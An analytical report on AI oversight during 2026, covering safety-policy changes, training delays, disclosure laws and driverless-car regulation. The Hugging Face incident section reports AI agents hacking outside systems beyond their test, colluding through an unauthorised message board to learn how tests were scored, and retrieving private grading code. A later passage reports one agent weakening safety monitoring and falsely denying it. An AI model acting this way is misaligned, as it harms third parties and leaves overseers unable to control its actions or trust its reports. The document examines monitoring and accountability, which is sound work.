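This is one of the clearest cases of a company citing competition as its reason for weakening a safeguard, which is what Critch and Hendrycks expected. Anthropic made the change openly and all at once, so it wasn't drift. The case also doesn't establish that Anthropic had no alternative, because a company that wants to continue has a reason to exaggerate how little its own restraint would achieve.

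Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added other kinds of oversight through regular Risk Reports, which outside experts review in some cases, and a public plan for improving safety. When announcing the policy, Anthropic (2026) said the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. With these changes, outsiders were likely to learn more about the dangers of Anthropic's models, but they no longer had the company's promise to stop if those dangers became too great.

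Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic lists three further revisions to the policy by the end of May. Frequent revision can improve a policy, but outsiders then have to keep checking what the company has promised.

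Companies other than Anthropic also weakened their safety commitments. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered an outside review in July, which found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

### Two companies slow down

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required it to hold back until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The company followed a voluntary rule even though doing so delayed its own model.

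OpenAI also had reason to be cautious because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. It had paused training new models for two weeks. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than a month after announcing the slowdown. By then it had confirmed the model's critical rating, meaning Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave the most advanced hacking features only to a small group of testers, including the US government. In one OpenAI test, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's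 most powerful cyber tools* adds that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. The company wanted time to make the model better aligned and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that someone could steal and use to run a copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

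Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model without waiting for its competitors. That weakens the argument that competition makes restraint by one company impossible. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could end it at any time. It had also listed its shares less than two weeks before the announcement. A company with less money or a weaker position might have found the same delay much harder to sustain.

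Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) suggests the delay will matter much less. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The group's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

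A six-week delay can have such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can use the time to find better training methods, so the model they start in January may be more capable than the one they would have started in November. They can also keep improving existing models.

Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new leading model in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that this would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up as AI research became automated:

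| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes as law | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. The comparison is still useful, because a wait that applies to every new model repeatedly interferes with AI's contribution to research, whereas most of the time lost to a single late start can be made up.

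The estimate of two to three days is for how much the delay slows AI progress, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks could be enough to close an important security gap even if the delay barely changed when dangerous capabilities arrived. Outsiders can judge whether the delay served its purpose only if Anthropic reports how it used the time.

Amodei still thinks halting AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly an employee's access, and would let the government block dangerous models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also came out in favour of pacing. A rule that applied to every company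 would remove much of the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause commitment, as the market access rule did for brokers.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI found out a week later. It had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and later said they would have prevented the attack. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI also said its monitor for models' reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

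These statements suggest that OpenAI had effective tools and wasn't using them. In Manheim and Homewood's measure, a monitor that could catch nearly everything still scores zero if nobody turns it on. OpenAI had treated a test as if it were safely separate from the outside world, and the loss of monitorability in newer models had little to do with the failure.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published its independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI also reported that on 19 July, five agents had used other agents' work to run commands on its own research computers and retrieve private grading code.

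Within weeks, OpenAI responded to the incident by pausing training, isolating its test environments more strictly and monitoring more of its agents. At a security conference in August, staff said the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

OpenAI also began to publish accounts of other incidents, and by 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most had happened in May or June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public heard about them only afterwards. At least part of the sudden rise in published incidents therefore came from greater openness rather than more misbehaviour.

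Disclosure was slower in other cases. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

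METR reported in October that it had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published the same month, says the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. This is a large increase in coverage, and it includes evaluations, where the July attack began. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, is less capable than Astra, so this rule alone would not cover it. OpenAI may monitor Sol in other ways.

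OpenAI's incident was the most visible, and it prompted people to look for similar problems elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen comparable escapes from test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its hacking tests, including attempts to create false online identities. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

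California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate protection (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case could make poor oversight more expensive for every developer, because a court might hold a company responsible for what its agents do even during a test. OpenAI says its ordinary safeguards would have worked, but this may not help its defence, since it chose to switch them off.

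The failure quickly restored some oversight, but it also showed that much of that oversight depended on decisions inside OpenAI. The company chose which incidents to publish and which models to monitor, and it could later publish fewer incidents or monitor fewer models unless a court or regulator prevented it.

### How much outside reviewers can see

Anthropic's Risk Reports let outsiders check the company's reasoning about safety. In one of them, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR published a review of that argument on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

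This reassurance is weak because it will disappear as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

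The review is good evidence both for and against Anthropic. Few companies would let an outsider examine such a report and publish a response this critical, and Anthropic's earlier policies hadn't produced a comparable review. But anyone who had read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of Anthropic's monitoring. Measures such as the Transparency Index can't detect this problem because they count what companies publish.

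Outside review also depends on employees willing to speak openly. On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for a "breach of trust". Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper that called for preserving chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information.

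The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

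Public evidence doesn't settle who was right. A company can have legitimate reasons to control how staff share sensitive information, even with an evaluator it invited. But employees who don't know the limits may say less than they are allowed to. METR could then receive every document it asked for and still miss a concern that someone inside the company would once have mentioned.

### Laws that require disclosure

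California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned several voluntary practices into legal duties. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new model they release. A company that releases a large model without such a report, as some did in 2025, could now face a penalty of up to $1 million.

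GovAI notes that companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This gives voluntary commitments some lasting value even when the company that wrote them changes its mind. However, SB 53 does not include the promise to pause. A developer may weaken its framework, as Anthropic did, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days.

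SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls also counts, but not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Developers might therefore not have to report an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, even though it was probably the most informative AI accident of the year.

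The law protects employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about serious dangers. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR, so employees have clearer legal protection when they report to a government office than when they go to the outside experts who may understand the problem best.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and regulators could impose penalties from August 2026. Developers must keep technical documents for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Most of this information goes to regulators rather than the public. Wan and colleagues expected the training data summaries to improve the public record, since the companies they scored had disclosed only 15% of the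 items about the properties of their data.

Companies can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that had signed at least part of it scored 11 points higher on the Transparency Index than those that hadn't, but the code was too new to have caused the difference. Without IBM, which scored 95, the gap is about four points.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready.

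The postponed rules deal more directly with human oversight than most of the disclosure laws do. They require developers to design high-risk systems that keep logs and that people can understand, override and stop. The design must also help people stay aware of the automation bias that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. The EU delayed these rules, which affect whether a bank employee can challenge a credit decision, for example, but kept its disclosure rules for developers of general models.

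The delay may have lasting effects. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are largely exempt unless their developers change the design significantly, so companies now have another 16 months to install screening and credit systems that don't meet the rules. Employers could also become more dependent on these systems in the meantime, because a system is more expensive to replace once an employer has reorganised its hiring around it.

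The postponement is a setback for oversight, but it came through a public legislative process and has an end date. EU legislators used the same amendment to ban AI apps that make fake nude images of people. In the United States, Lotz reports a continuing debate over whether federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The federal government was also developing a process for evaluating models before release, but in August companies still didn't know how long reviews would take or exactly which models they would cover.

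### Driverless cars

Regulators of driverless cars have kept more control than regulators of general AI models, even though the cars have no human driver. Waymo's cars, for example, make nearly every driving decision without human approval, so they have almost no oversight when it is measured by approvals per action. Staff can send guidance when a car can't handle a situation, but they don't drive it remotely.

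Regulators also oversee automated driving systems. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving these systems, and it publishes much of the data. It eased the reporting rules in 2025, for example by excluding some minor crashes, but kept the basic duty to report. California requires companies to hold permits, which it can suspend or restrict.

Reporting rules have not always worked. When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the company's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging. Regulators learned about it from video of the crash, and Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. A reporting rule is much stronger when investigators can check reports against other evidence and punish false ones.

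On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch of road closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway trips across the country, for the second time that year. It continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

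California's regulator restricted one of Waymo's activities without shutting down the whole service, and it acted before anyone was injured. Waymo's overall safety record did not prevent the restriction. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Outsiders can check parts of that analysis against public crash reports. A service can have a low injury rate and still respond dangerously to road closures, and regulators need different evidence to detect each.

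Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. Recalls give regulators and owners a formal record of faults that a software company might otherwise fix, or leave unfixed, without telling anyone.

Some of the oversight of driverless cars would be hard to copy for general AI models. Cars operate on public roads, where people can film their mistakes, and a regulator can define a freeway more easily than a dangerous use of a coding agent. But driverless cars also have stronger rules. California can withdraw Waymo's permission to use a type of road, whereas SB 53 requires disclosure and gives the state no general power to withdraw a model.

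### Does oversight rise only after failures?

A visible failure made OpenAI act faster. It already had the technical means to monitor the July test, but it extended its monitoring only after the attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed it.

Oversight of a system can also increase before that system causes a disaster. Companies disclosed more in 2024 because researchers asked them to. California and the EU passed their laws before the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay of pretraining. Companies and legislators might not have acted if nothing had ever gone wrong, though, since concern about future accidents draws on earlier ones.

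How long an increase in oversight lasts seems to depend on who can reverse it. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted 29 months, and by the end of 2025 several companies had withdrawn information they had published for the Transparency Index. Mandatory crash reporting for driverless cars has lasted more than five years, despite some loosening. Legal duties can change too, as the EU's postponement shows, but only through a public decision by people outside the company.

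OpenAI's broader monitoring is only a few months old, so it is too early to know whether it will last. Precautions are easiest to fund in the first months after an accident. A better test will come after a year or two without a public incident, when monitoring every training run will still cost money and managers can cite the clean record as a reason to do less of it.
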